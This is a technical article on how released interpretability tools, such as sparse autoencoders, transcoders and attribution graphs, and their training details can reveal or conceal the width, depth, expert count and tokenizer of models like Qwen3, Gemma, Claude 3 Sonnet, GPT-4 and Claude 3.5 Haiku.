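Sparse autoencoders, though, can benefit from separating the experts. Bistras and Johnson gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router picks an expert, only that expert's dictionary is available, and it can contribute up to four features. The resulting SAE explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they shuffled which expert went with which dictionary, this fell to 38.7%. A transcoder with the same layout explained 43.2%, or 11.8% with shuffling.

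Anyone who opened such a tool would find 128 dictionaries, and settings showing that eight are used for each token, since the tool has to follow the model's router. One of the paper's comparison SAEs has only eight dictionaries of 8,192 features each, one for the router's first choice, one for its second and so on. This layout shows that eight experts are active but not how many there are in total. The SAE still explained 48.1% of the variance. Bistras and Johnson tested a single layer with a short training run of ten million tokens, so the gap might change with more training.

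None of these dictionaries has a dimension that matches an expert's hidden size (704 in Gemma 4 26B-A4B), because they work on vectors with the model's full width. To disclose the hidden size, a tool has to read the neurons inside an expert. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on these neurons in several MoE models, but each probe used at most 64 of them. A probe on all the neurons of one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would have 768 weights, one for each neuron.

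The hidden size was the last number needed to calculate the total. With three matrices per expert, 128 experts per layer, a width of 2,048, a hidden size of 768 and 48 layers, the experts have 3 × 128 × 2,048 × 768 × 48 parameters, or 29.0 billion, which is 95% of the model.

### Features labelled by expert

A tool's labels can disclose a model's experts even when its tensor shapes do not. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the output of the MoE block at three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each SAE has 1,048,576 features and an encoder with the usual 2,048 columns.

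They then worked out which experts activate each feature. Because the encoder's input here is a sum of expert outputs, the score of feature i before the SAE selects its active features is also a sum:

g₁·(eᵢ·u₁) + … + g₈·(eᵢ·u₈) + bᵢ

Here eᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder and bᵢ is its bias. Each term except the bias belongs to one expert, so the split between experts is exact. For 57% to 62% of the features, depending on the layer, exactly one expert supplied at least a fifth of the activation on average. Each of the 128 experts did this for some features, so a list of features with their main experts would show how many experts there are.

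The list would also show what the experts do. Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe samples of each expert's features at layer 30. Expert 50 mostly handles Java development (87% of its sampled features), and expert 57 handles front-end web code. When GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 experts into groups, 28 fell under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this allocation might reflect the mix of topics in the training data, which Alibaba has not disclosed, but this is a conjecture and they tested only one model. A competitor might find the topic mix more useful than the number of experts.

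Work on other models suggests that experts are less clearly specialised. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used SAE features to predict which experts the router would choose in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It sorted the 20 most predictive features for each expert by meaning and found an average of 11.3 groups, fewer than the 16.6 expected by chance but far more than one. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs. If experts in other models are this mixed, a count of "computing experts" is poor evidence about the training data.

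All of this analysis requires the model as well as the SAE. Zhuo and colleagues needed each expert's separate output, and Lasy and colleagues needed the router's choices, neither of which the SAE files contain.

One might be able to count the experts from the files alone if the SAE reads the MoE block's output. An expert's hidden layer has 768 units, so its outputs lie in a subspace with at most 768 of the 2,048 dimensions. Features that come mainly from one expert should have decoder directions close to that expert's subspace, and with thousands of features per expert, the directions might separate into 128 clusters. This would be difficult because many features get contributions from several experts. It would be even harder with Qwen-Scope, whose SAEs read the residual stream, which also contains the outputs of all the earlier layers.

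Published examples can reveal part of the same information. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues at Intel Labs trained an SAE with 28,672 features on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 256 routed experts per layer. The SAE reads the vector that enters the router, so its shape doesn't depend on the experts. But their paper, *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale* (2025), has a table of the experts that process particular words, such as "Wait" and "probably". The highest expert number in the table is 183, so a reader could conclude from the table alone that the model has at least 183 experts.

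A simplified diagram of a model's computation can hide its experts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* analyzes which experts matter for the computation behind a prompt in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. After the less important parts were removed, no routed experts remained in the last five of the 30 layers, although each of those layers has 128. Someone who had only the simplified diagram could mistake those layers for dense ones.

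### Tools made by outsiders

The researchers who trained these expert-level tools didn't need the developers' help, because they could download the models. *SAE Interprets MoE* comes partly from researchers at ByteDance, which competes with Alibaba. Lasy and colleagues didn't train their own SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, since another researcher had already put a set on Hugging Face.

SAEs from outside researchers sometimes cover more parts of a model than the developer's own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of three dense Qwen3 models. These SAEs cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and were trained on a public text dataset. Qwen-Scope has only residual stream SAEs, which Alibaba trained on private data.

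Qwen3.8-27B isn't part of Qwen-Scope, but *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent release on Hugging Face, contains an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers. Each SAE has 40,960 features, eight times the model's width of 5,120, and was trained on 110 million tokens of coding text. The SAEs were made to select features for training a draft model, a small model that speeds up a larger one by proposing tokens for it to accept or reject.

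The SAE files show a depth of 64 and a width of 5,120, the same as for Qwen3.5-27B. But the SAEs' maker had to run Qwen3.8-27B to collect the activations, and the configuration file needed to run it already contains both numbers. Alibaba disclosed them when it released the model, so withholding SAEs would not have kept them secret. Outsiders can't collect activations from a closed model, so its developer alone decides whether any such tools become public.

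## Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: autoencoders described but not released

Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model at the time, and OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues described Anthropic's SAEs on 21 May 2024, and Gao and colleagues described OpenAI's about two weeks later. Both papers explain the methods in detail, but neither company released the SAEs for its closed model.

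| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest SAE | 33,554,432 | About 16 million |
| Reading point | Residual stream | Residual stream |
| Layer | Halfway through the model | Five sixths of the way through |
| Model's width and depth | Not given | Not given |
| SAE weights | Not released | Not released |
| What outsiders can browse | Example texts for features | Example texts for features |

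Anthropic also trained two smaller SAEs, with 1,048,576 and 4,194,304 features. OpenAI trained its largest SAE on 40 billion tokens and trained others for a series of smaller models with the same architecture as GPT-4.

### What Anthropic left out, and why

Templeton and colleagues write that Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons, and that this affected the paper. They omit the model's size and the units on some plots, and they display text with a simplified tokenizer. They refer readers to *Core Views on AI Safety* for Anthropic's general approach to publishing, but don't explain the individual omissions.

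*Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the shapes of the SAE's matrices in terms of the number of features and the width of the residual stream. It states the number of features for each SAE but gives the width only as a variable.

Templeton and colleagues plot the best loss they could reach for each compute budget. Absolute numbers of operations on that plot could have revealed the model's width, because the compute needed to train an SAE depends on it. With F features and a width of d, the encoder and decoder each have F·d weights. Each weight takes about six arithmetic operations per training token, so the total is about 12·F·d operations per token. A reader who also knew the number of features and tokens could then solve for d. For the largest SAE, each billion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations at a width of 8,192 and 4.9 × 10²¹ at a width of 12,288.

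This estimate would be rough, since developers can train an SAE in more than one way. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips most of the work for inactive features, which in theory cuts the computation by up to a factor of six. An outsider would need to know whether Anthropic did something similar and how it counted operations.

The loss can also reveal the model's width. Before training, Templeton and colleagues rescale the residual stream vectors so that their average squared length equals the width. Their SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance, so the average squared error is at most 35% of the width. If a plot showed an error of 2,800 on this scale, the width would have to be at least 8,000. The paper does report the percentage of variance explained, but this doesn't reveal the width because it doesn't depend on it. Gao and colleagues rescale every vector to a length of 1 and report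 errors relative to a simple baseline, so their numbers don't reveal the width either.

The simplified tokenizer hides where Claude's real tokens begin and end. The paper highlights the parts of each example text that a feature responds to, so real token boundaries would have exposed some of the vocabulary. OpenAI is more open about its tokenizers, and in 2025 it open-sourced the one for its gpt-oss models, which extends the tokenizer for the closed model GPT-4o.

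The example texts come from two public datasets, The Pile and Common Crawl, so they don't expose Anthropic's training data either. However, Anthropic trained the SAEs on text similar to part of its own pretraining data.

### Other results that could have exposed the width

Publishing a single feature's direction would have revealed Sonnet's width as precisely as releasing the whole SAE. In one of the paper's best-known examples, Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They did this by adding more of the feature's direction, which is one of the decoder's 33,554,432 columns, to the residual stream.

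A large table of similarities between features would also have revealed the model's width, though this is less obvious. Templeton and colleagues measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their directions. They published a two-dimensional map of the features, which doesn't contain enough information to recover the width. If they had published the exact cosines between every pair of 20,000 features, the rank of that table (the number of linearly independent rows) couldn't have exceeded the model's width, because the directions lie in a space with that many dimensions. For a model with a width below 20,000, the rank would almost certainly equal the width, and anyone could calculate it from the table.

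Templeton and colleagues also tested whether the SAE's features merely matched individual neurons, the units in the hidden layers of the MLP blocks. For a random subset of features in the smallest SAE, they measured each feature's correlation with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the highest correlation was 0.3 or less.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* compares features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the neurons in all earlier layers, but it doesn't say how many neurons it checked. If a model has L layers, a width of d, and MLP hidden layers four times that width, its first half has 2·L·d neurons. The count would therefore have given the product of depth and width, and anyone who later learned one could have calculated the other. A model shaped like GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, has about 2.4 million neurons in its first half.

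Position labels on a small sample of neurons can reveal roughly how many neurons a layer has. Templeton and colleagues also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. If 100 random neurons come from one layer and each is labelled with its position in that layer, the highest label will on average be about 99% of the layer's hidden size.

The published results do imply that Sonnet processes images and text in the same residual stream, at least by the middle layer. Anthropic trained the SAEs only on text, yet many features respond to images of a thing as well as to text about it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responds to pictures of the bridge.

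### Guesses at Sonnet's width

Readers outside Anthropic tried to estimate the width anyway, mainly to work out the SAEs' expansion factors. Earlier SAEs often had two to eight times as many features as the model had dimensions, and Anthropic's were clearly much larger. One reader assumed Sonnet had the same architecture as GPT-3, which gives a width of about 12,000. Another thought it was closer in size to Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with a width of about 8,200.

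One attempt at an upper limit on Sonnet's width started from a prediction market, where forecasters thought that Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, probably had between one and two trillion parameters. Sonnet is smaller, so it might have at most one trillion. Assuming Sonnet has 96 layers, like GPT-3, the 12·L·d² rule then gives a width of no more than about 30,000.

| Assumption | Width | 12·L·d² estimate | Expansion factor of the largest SAE | Decoder file for the smallest SAE |
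|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shape as Llama 70B (80 layers) | 8,192 | 64 billion | 4,096 | 34 GB |
| Same shape as GPT-3 (96 layers) | 12,288 | 174 billion | 2,731 | 52 GB |
| One trillion parameters, 96 layers | 30,000 | 1.0 trillion | 1,118 | 126 GB |

The highest of these widths is less than four times the lowest, but the corresponding parameter counts differ by a factor of 16. The upper limit isn't firm either, because it relies on a forecast about a different model. A dense model with one trillion parameters and only 60 layers would have a width of about 37,000.

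The dictionary sizes don't narrow down the model's width. All three are powers of two, so if Anthropic had made them whole multiples of the width, as Alibaba did with Qwen-Scope, the width would also have to be a power of two, which would favor 8,192 over 12,288. But developers often choose powers of two for convenience. For example, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features for GPT-2 small, which is 42⅔ times the model's width.

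The decoder matrix from any of the three SAEs would have revealed the model's width. Because the number of features is public, an outsider could have calculated the width from the file size alone. At four bytes per number, the candidate widths in the table would produce files that differ by tens of gigabytes.

File size may have been a reason to withhold the largest SAE. At a model width of 12,288, its two matrices would contain about 825 billion numbers and take up 3.3 terabytes. But the smallest SAE would take up only about 100 gigabytes, so size can't explain why Anthropic released none of them.

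### Layer positions given as fractions

Both papers give the SAEs' position as a fraction of the model's depth but not as a layer number, so readers can't work out how many layers the model has. Templeton and colleagues say their SAEs read the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues say theirs read a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. For GPT-2 small, which is public, Gao and colleagues give both the fraction and the layer number.

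Other researchers lose little by not knowing the layer number, because they usually need only the fraction. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have interesting, abstract features. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end that would contain many features but wouldn't yet be specialized for predicting the next token. Someone repeating either experiment on a model with a different number of layers can use the same relative position, but the original layer number wouldn't help them.

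If GPT-4 has a layer at exactly five sixths of its depth, its number of layers is a multiple of six, such as 96 or 120. But Gao and colleagues use the same fraction for the whole series of GPT-4-like models of different sizes, so they may have rounded it. In a 100-layer model, for example, layer 83 would also be about five sixths of the way through.

Giving a layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth hides that depth only if the layer number does not appear in any file name, configuration file or web page. The labels in Gemma Scope 2 give both the fraction and the layer number, so they disclose the depth.

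Gao and colleagues used a similar approach for GPT-4's training compute. They replaced the model's residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse its predictions became. The result was about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Readers can judge from this how much information the SAE loses, but not how much compute OpenAI used.

### A training constant tied to GPT-4's width

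Minor settings in an SAE's training can also reveal the model's width. The clearest example in Gao and colleagues' paper comes from their solution to a common problem in large SAEs, where many features stop activating early in training and never recover. They count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for about 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. In Anthropic's largest SAE, about 65% did.

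To prevent this, they also train dead features to reconstruct the SAE's error, x − x̂, where x is an activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Only the k_aux dead features with the highest scores are used, where k_aux is a constant. Training also penalizes the error that remains, with a small weight, so dead features keep learning and can become useful again. With this and a better starting point for the encoder, only 7% of the features in the 16-million-feature SAE were dead.

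According to the appendix, k_aux is a power of two close to half the model's width. For GPT-2 small, half the width is 384 and k_aux is 512. The paper doesn't state k_aux for GPT-4, but anyone who knew it could have estimated the model's width from it. For each value of k_aux, the table shows the widths for which that value is the power of two closest, by ratio, to half the width.

| k_aux | Possible width |
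|---|---|
| 512 | 724 to 1,448 |
| 4,096 | 5,793 to 11,585 |
| 8,192 | 11,585 to 23,170 |
| 16,384 | 23,170 to 46,341 |

Each value narrows the width to a range spanning a factor of two, tighter than the range outsiders had for Claude 3 Sonnet. A value of 8,192, for example, would fit a width of 12,288 but rule out a width of 8,192. The exact limits are uncertain because "close to" doesn't specify how to measure closeness. Measured by difference instead of ratio, 256 and 512 are equally close to GPT-2 small's 384.

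Elsewhere in the appendix, Gao and colleagues say that k_aux is typically 512. If they followed their own rule, GPT-4's value must be different, because 512 would imply a width less than twice that of GPT-2 small. With a less familiar model, a reader could easily use the typical value by mistake and make a confident estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten.

Either the rule or the value is harmless to publish if the other stays private. OpenAI could publish the rule because it kept GPT-4's value private, and it could instead have published the value and withheld the rule. The risk is that these details often end up in different places, such as a paper's appendix and a configuration file, and someone checking one may not think about the other.

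### Other settings and experiments

The number of features active at once, k, could also have helped readers estimate GPT-4's width. An SAE becomes pointless as k approaches the model's width, because it can then reconstruct almost any vector without finding sparse features. For GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, Gao and colleagues saw signs of this at k = 256 and clear problems at k = 512. If GPT-4's SAEs broke down at the same fractions of its width, a plot showing the k at which clear problems began would give the width to within a factor of about two. But the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 covers only small values of k.

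To detect this kind of breakdown in GPT-2 small, they calculated how often the most active features fire, averaged over as many features as the model has dimensions (768). The same average for GPT-4 would have been safe to publish, but including the number of features would have disclosed the model's exact number of dimensions.

Most settings reveal much less. Gao and colleagues say they split the 16-million-feature SAE into 512 parts to fit it onto their chips. Training stores about four numbers per weight: the weight itself, two running averages for the optimizer, and a smoothed copy of the weight. At four bytes per number, each part would need about 1 megabyte for every dimension of the model. If each chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, GPT-4's width would have to be below about 76,000, a limit too high to rule out any plausible guess.

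The training compute is more sensitive because the paper already gives two of the three numbers in the compute formula, about 16 million features and 40 billion tokens. With these, the formula gives roughly 8 × 10¹⁸ operations for each dimension of the model. Anyone who knew the total number of operations for this run could therefore estimate GPT-4's width, although OpenAI's faster code makes the formula's factor of 12 unreliable.

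### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, announced on 6 June 2024, lists the paper, code for using the autoencoders, a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a feature viewer. It lists no weights for any GPT-4 SAE and doesn't explain why. The viewer covers GPT-2 small and the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, and shows texts in which each feature is active, such as phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

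The code, the GPT-2 small files and the GPT-4 examples gave other researchers most of what they needed to use the method. They could test the code on GPT-2 small, whose width was already public, and then train their own SAEs on any open-weight model. They could also use the GPT-4 examples to judge whether features in a much larger model still made sense. Neither the files nor the examples disclose any of GPT-4's dimensions.

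Outsiders could have made only limited use of GPT-4's SAE weights without the model's activations, but researchers can learn some things from an SAE's weights alone. Gao and colleagues analyzed the feature directions in one encoder and found that the residual stream seems to consist of two parts, which use about 25% and 75% of its dimensions. Features in the smaller part tend to respond to only a few different tokens. Outsiders can't check whether GPT-4 has the same structure.

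Outsiders also can't independently check the quality of the GPT-4 features, because they have only a viewer and must rely on OpenAI's choice of texts and its measurements. OpenAI said that many of the features were still hard to interpret and that some activated with no clear pattern.

### Releases since 2024

As far as public announcements show, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released the weights of a sparse autoencoder, transcoder or probe trained on one of its closed models by September 2026.

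On 7 May 2026, Anthropic came closest to releasing autoencoders for a closed model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn a model's activations into readable text. They trained NLAs on four closed models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. However, the accompanying announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), offers trained NLAs only for several open models, though it also provides the training code. The NLAs read a layer described in the paper only as "middle-to-late", which is even less specific than the fractions from 2024.

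Anthropic still hasn't disclosed more about Claude 3 Sonnet either. Templeton and colleagues posted a new edition of their paper in May 2026, two years after the first, and it still omits the model's size.

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the architecture of the company's most advanced models remained secret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), published on 13 November, describes small research models that the company trained to be easier to understand, with most of their weights set to zero. Neuronpedia's *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* page has a browser for their features and a link to files on Hugging Face. Any dimensions in those files belong to the research models, so OpenAI can publish them without disclosing anything about the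 models it sells.

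## Claude 3.5 Haiku: layers, training cost and tokenizer in published circuit research

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 each read a single layer, so Anthropic and OpenAI could hide a model's depth by giving that layer's position as a fraction. Circuit tracing makes this harder because it follows a computation from layer to layer and needs tools that cover every layer. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that use it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its small production model at the time. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to behaviors such as planning rhymes and recalling facts.

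The method uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in place of the model's MLP blocks. For each prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how strongly each affects later features and the output. Anthropic published interactive graphs, example texts for thousands of features, training advice and the code for the graph viewer. It did not release the CLTs' weights, so outsiders have only what the papers state and display.

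### The 18-layer model is not Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on two models, Haiku and a small research model they call 18L.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | Not given |
| Total features in the CLTs | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Training tokens for the largest CLT | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Features active per token, largest CLT | 88 | 235 |
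| Reconstruction error, largest CLT | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Some secondary accounts treat 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the same model. *How Anthropic's Path Tracing Reveals the Inner Workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku*, an article by AI Frontier Lectures, refers to "the 18‑layer Claude 3.5 Haiku model". It also repeats the finding that a CLT reproduces the original model's output about half the time, which Ameisen and colleagues measured on 18L.

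Readers can easily mistake 18L's 18 layers for Haiku's depth because the paper moves between the two models. Most of its examples come from 18L, but it switches to Haiku for addition, where the patterns are clearer. Using 18 as Haiku's depth in the 12·L·d² rule would give a precise-looking parameter estimate with no basis.

The results hint that Haiku is larger than 18L. Haiku's biggest CLT has three times as many features as 18L's and was trained on five times as many tokens, yet its error is nearly twice as high. The comparison isn't enough to work out Haiku's width or depth, because the error also depends on the training data and on how many features are active.

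### Why a CLT records depth

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one group of features for each MLP block. Each group has one encoder, plus a decoder for its own block and every later one. A publisher can't hide the model's depth by dropping some of the groups, because the CLT would no longer cover the whole model. Removing the layer numbers doesn't help either, because anyone can put the groups in order by counting their decoders, from the most in the first group to only one in the last.

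Strictly speaking, this counts MLP blocks rather than layers. 18L has no MLP block in its first layer (layer 0), so its CLT has 17 encoders and 17 × 18 / 2 = 153 decoders. A CLT for Gemma 3 270M, which also has 18 layers, has 18 encoders and 171 decoders.

An outsider with only the weights of 18L's CLT would conclude that the model has 17 layers. This would barely affect an estimate of its size, because by the usual rule 17 ordinary layers have 204d² parameters, and adding a layer with only attention brings the total to 208d².

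According to a footnote, 18L has no MLP block in its first layer. The footnote gives no reason, and nothing in it suggests that Haiku has the same design. Layer labels could also reveal the missing block. Ameisen and colleagues show sample features from layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 of 18L. If the groups in their CLT were labeled from 1 to 17, the model could have either 17 layers numbered from one, or 18 layers numbered from zero with no MLP block in the first. A set of attention SAEs for all 18 layers would show that the second explanation is correct. A release with several kinds of tools can therefore expose an unusual design choice that no document mentions.

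Per-layer transcoders that people can use to trace circuits also disclose a model's depth. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for tracing circuits in open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. It notes that finding a circuit generally takes at least one dictionary per layer. To change a feature's activity, a user gives the library a layer number, a token position, the feature's number and a new value. Because the library requires the layer number, a publisher couldn't withhold it the way it could withhold the label on a single SAE.

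The library also needs the model, because it uses the model's attention patterns for each prompt. If Anthropic released only Haiku's CLT, outsiders couldn't trace circuits in Haiku. They could calculate how strongly one feature feeds directly into another by comparing the first feature's decoders with the second one's encoder. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest such connections are between features that are never active together, so they have no effect on the model. Filtering them out requires running the model on real text to record which features are active.

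### What the Haiku graphs show about layers

In the feature displays, Haiku's samples have only the headings "First layer", "Mid-layer" and "Final layer", while 18L's have layer numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues also changed how they draw the graphs. A feature's height on the page depends on its layer in the methods paper, but in the Haiku paper it depends on the longest path connecting the feature to the prompt's tokens. In the Haiku paper, they also merge all the error nodes at each token position into one. An error node stands for the part of an MLP block's output that the CLT failed to reproduce. If the nodes were separate, a full graph would have one per MLP block at each position, and a reader could count the blocks. They don't say in the paper whether secrecy was a reason for either change.

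The new layout still gives a lower bound on the model's depth. Every connection between features runs from an earlier layer to a later one, so the features along a path are all in different layers. If the longest path in a graph passes through 15 features, the model must have at least 15 MLP blocks.

This minimum may be well below the real number of layers, because CLTs shorten paths. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 for a CLT on 18L, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. The average gives more weight to influential paths, and the longest path in a graph with hundreds of features could be much longer. Combining many graphs would raise the minimum but couldn't rule out more layers.

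Feature numbers would reveal more if they gave each feature's position within its layer. The highest position among several hundred features would then be close to the number of features per layer. A CLT normally has the same number of features in each layer, so dividing the total of 30 million across all of Haiku's layers by that number would give the number of layers.

### Working backwards from a training cost

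The cost of training a CLT depends on the model's width and depth. As with an SAE, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Each feature has one encoder vector of length d and, on average, about L/2 decoder vectors of the same length. With T tokens and F features in total, the number of operations is therefore about

C = 6 · T · F · d · (1 + L/2)

Ameisen and colleagues give estimated costs for two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, so anyone can check this formula against known dimensions.

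| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Actual width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Actual layers | 26 | 42 |
| Operations by the formula | 3.87 × 10²⁰ | 7.10 × 10²¹ |
| Operations in the paper | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |

The formula is within 3% of the published training compute for both models. The gap grows to about 5% if the decoders are counted exactly, with (L + 1)/2 per feature, so the paper probably uses a similar approximation. A published chip time would work as well as an operation count. The paper also lists the 9B run as taking 3,844 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, at 50% efficiency. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so this again gives 6.9 × 10²¹ operations.

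Suppose Gemma 2 9B's architecture were secret and an outsider knew only the training compute and the numbers of features and tokens. Dividing gives d · (1 + L/2) ≈ 76,700, which many combinations of d and L satisfy.

| Layers | Width that fits the cost | 12·L·d² estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,970 | 11.7 billion |
| 30 | 4,792 | 8.3 billion |
| 42 | 3,485 | 6.1 billion |
| 60 | 2,473 | 4.4 billion |

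A reasonable guess about the model's proportions narrows this down a lot. The five dense models in Qwen-Scope are 73 to 128 times as wide as they are deep. If the secret model's ratio were in the same range, it would have 34 to 45 layers and an estimated 5.8 to 7.5 billion parameters. The rule gives 6.5 billion parameters for the model's true dimensions.

The model's exact width would be less useful here than the training cost. With the same range of proportions, a width of 3,584 gives a wider range of sizes, from 4.3 to 7.6 billion parameters. The training cost roughly fixes the product of width and depth, so if the model is shallower than the outsider assumed, it must also be wider, and the two errors partly cancel. An outsider could therefore learn more about a model's size from a rounded training cost in an appendix than from an SAE's weights.

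The published research does not give the compute used for the largest run on Haiku. That run used about 30 million features and 16 billion tokens, so the formula becomes C ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ · d · (1 + L/2). If Haiku had the shape of Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 126,000 H100 hours, but Haiku's real shape could be quite different. For 18L, whose depth is public, a compute figure would have been enough to calculate the width.

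Ameisen and colleagues told other researchers what to budget for by giving costs for Gemma, which disclosed nothing about a Claude model. People planning to train a CLT would be using an open-weight model anyway.

Other details in the same appendix could have been used to estimate the compute. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of operations. If a configuration file had shown that Haiku's learning rate was a fifth of the rate for a Gemma run with a known number of operations, Haiku's run would have taken about 25 times as many.

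The appendix also says that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses more network bandwidth than training per-layer transcoders, by a factor equal to the number of layers. If the appendix had given a measured ratio for Haiku, that ratio would have equaled the model's number of layers.

Two such details together could in principle give both the width and the depth. A CLT's decoder weights start as random numbers between −1/√(L·d) and 1/√(L·d), so the limits of this range give L·d. Subtracting half of L·d from the 76,700 in the example should then leave d. But with the actual values for Gemma 2 9B, this gives a width of about 1,400 instead of 3,584. The two numbers being subtracted are nearly equal, so the formula's 3% error becomes a 61% error in the width. An outsider would need unrounded figures, which are more likely to appear in a configuration file or training log than in a paper.

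### Capital letters and numbers in the tokenizer

No matrix in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a dimension equal to the vocabulary size, but an attribution graph has to show the prompt's tokens. In 2024, Anthropic used a simplified tokenizer to display text for Claude 3 Sonnet. Its 2025 papers show part of the real tokenizer.

Ameisen and colleagues give 18L the name of a made-up organization, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". They explain that the tokenizer has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model actually predicts the lowercase token "dag".

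Haiku's tokenizer works in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues list two capitalization tokens, which their plots show as ↑ and ⇪, and a newline token. ⇪ presumably stands for Caps Lock, and ↑ probably capitalizes only the first letter. With these markers, "dag", "Dag" and "DAG" can share one vocabulary entry. The newline symbol also appears in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), in a prompt that asks Haiku to answer as a preschool student.

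The research on addition shows that the tokenizer encodes each number from 0 to 999 as a single token, because an appendix to the methods paper plots how strongly certain features promote each of these tokens.

### What outsiders found by counting tokens

People outside Anthropic had already been studying the tokenizer through the product. Soon after the release of Claude 3, Rando and Tramèr asked Claude to repeat a text and watched the reply arrive over the network, as they describe in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*. Anthropic was sending the reply one token at a time, so each piece was a token.

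Later studies used Anthropic's token counter, a service that reports how many tokens a text contains. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* describes the method. If adding a string to a message raises the count by one, the string is a single token. But the count also depends on the message's first character, and the service ignores line breaks at the end, so the study placed each string between two § signs to get consistent results.

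The study found 36,495 tokens after testing about 277,000 candidates. Around 93% of those tokens came from trying the vocabularies of other published tokenizers, including OpenAI's. Tokenizers trained on similar text evidently share many entries, which limits how much a competitor could gain from Claude's.

An estimator built from this list came within about 1% of the real count for English prose and 4 to 5% for code. One of its main weaknesses was words in capitals. Anthropic's service counts "STRATEGY" as two tokens, but the estimator couldn't split the word into larger pieces and fell back on single characters. The Caps Lock token could explain the count simply, with one token for the marker and one for "strategy". The study treats words in capitals as separate entries and doesn't discuss markers.

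*ctok*, a software package whose latest version dates from November 2026, does use markers. Before counting tokens, it rewrites text in lower case, with symbols for capital letters and for the beginning and end of each word. It then looks for the smallest number of known pieces that cover the result. Its vocabulary for models from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.6, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 48,813 pieces. Its counts were exact for all 250 documents in a test set of code not used to build the vocabulary.

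The outside studies also agree with Anthropic's papers on how the tokenizer splits numbers. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* reports 1,006 tokens that it initially missed, nearly all of them three-digit numbers, of which there are 1,000 (000 to 999). *ctok* splits longer numbers into groups of three from the right, so 12345 becomes 12 and 345.

Different ways of splitting a text can give the same total, so exact counts don't prove that the pieces are right. The documentation for *ctok* therefore describes its output as one possible split, and notes that Claude doesn't expose the real boundaries. The published graphs provide a useful check because they show capitalization tokens directly, while an outsider working from counts can only infer them.

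These details can also go out of date. Willison reported in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (April 2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to be the first model with a changed tokenizer. Anthropic said the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. For Opus 4.7 and later models, *ctok* has only 15,283 pieces. This vocabulary still uses markers for capitals, but it splits "hello" into "h" and "ello", whereas the older one has the whole word.

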